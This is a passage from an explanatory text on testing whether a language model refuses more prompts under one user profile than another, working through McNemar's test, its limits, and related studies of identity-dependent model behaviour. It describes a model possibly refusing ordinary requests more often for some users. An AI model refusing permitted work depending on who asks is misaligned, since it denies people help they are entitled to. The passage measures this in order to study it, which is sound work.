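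The model refuses 7% of prompts under A and 5% under B. The 940 prompts with the same outcome under both profiles say nothing about which profile gets more refusals, so McNemar's test uses only the other 60. If the profile had no effect, about 30 of these should fall on each side. The statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40 - 20)^2}{40 + 20} = 6.67$$

The p-value is about 0.01, so a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 100 such tests if the profile made no difference. The estimated gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.5.

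An ordinary chi-square test, the kind Poole-Dayan and colleagues used, would ignore the pairing and treat the results as coming from two unrelated sets of prompts. It would compare 70 refusals with 50 and give a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The result is evidence of about 20 extra refusals per 1,000 prompts, but it doesn't show that the profile caused all 40 refusals. Some borderline prompts would switch between refusal and answer on any rerun, which adds cases in both directions. The developer would have to repeat the runs to learn which prompts reliably produce the extra refusals.

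The test also doesn't show that the refusals are wrong. If profile A described a 14-year-old and the prompts asked how to buy alcohol, the same numbers could mean that a safety policy was working. To judge the refusals, the developer has to read the 60 prompts and apply the rule about content and presentation. The profile's wording, rather than the attribute, may also have caused the gap, since Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group can produce gaps in opposite directions. Finally, the test doesn't identify which training data, if any, led the model to respond this way.

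The p-value is also valid only if the prompts are independent, not rewordings of the same few questions, and the developer planned a single comparison. A developer who compared every pair of 18 identities would run 153 tests and could expect one or two results this strong by chance.

A non-significant result wouldn't prove equal treatment either. If the model refused 30 prompts about anatomy only under A and 30 about weapons only under B, the statistic would be zero even though the profile changed 60 outcomes. The test also misses changes too small to turn an answer into a refusal. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) uses a more sensitive measure for yes-or-no questions. It puts the same medical question after conversations with different users and compares the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No". This measure would detect a fall in the probability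 of "Yes" from 90% to 60% for one group, even if "Yes" stayed the most likely answer for everyone.
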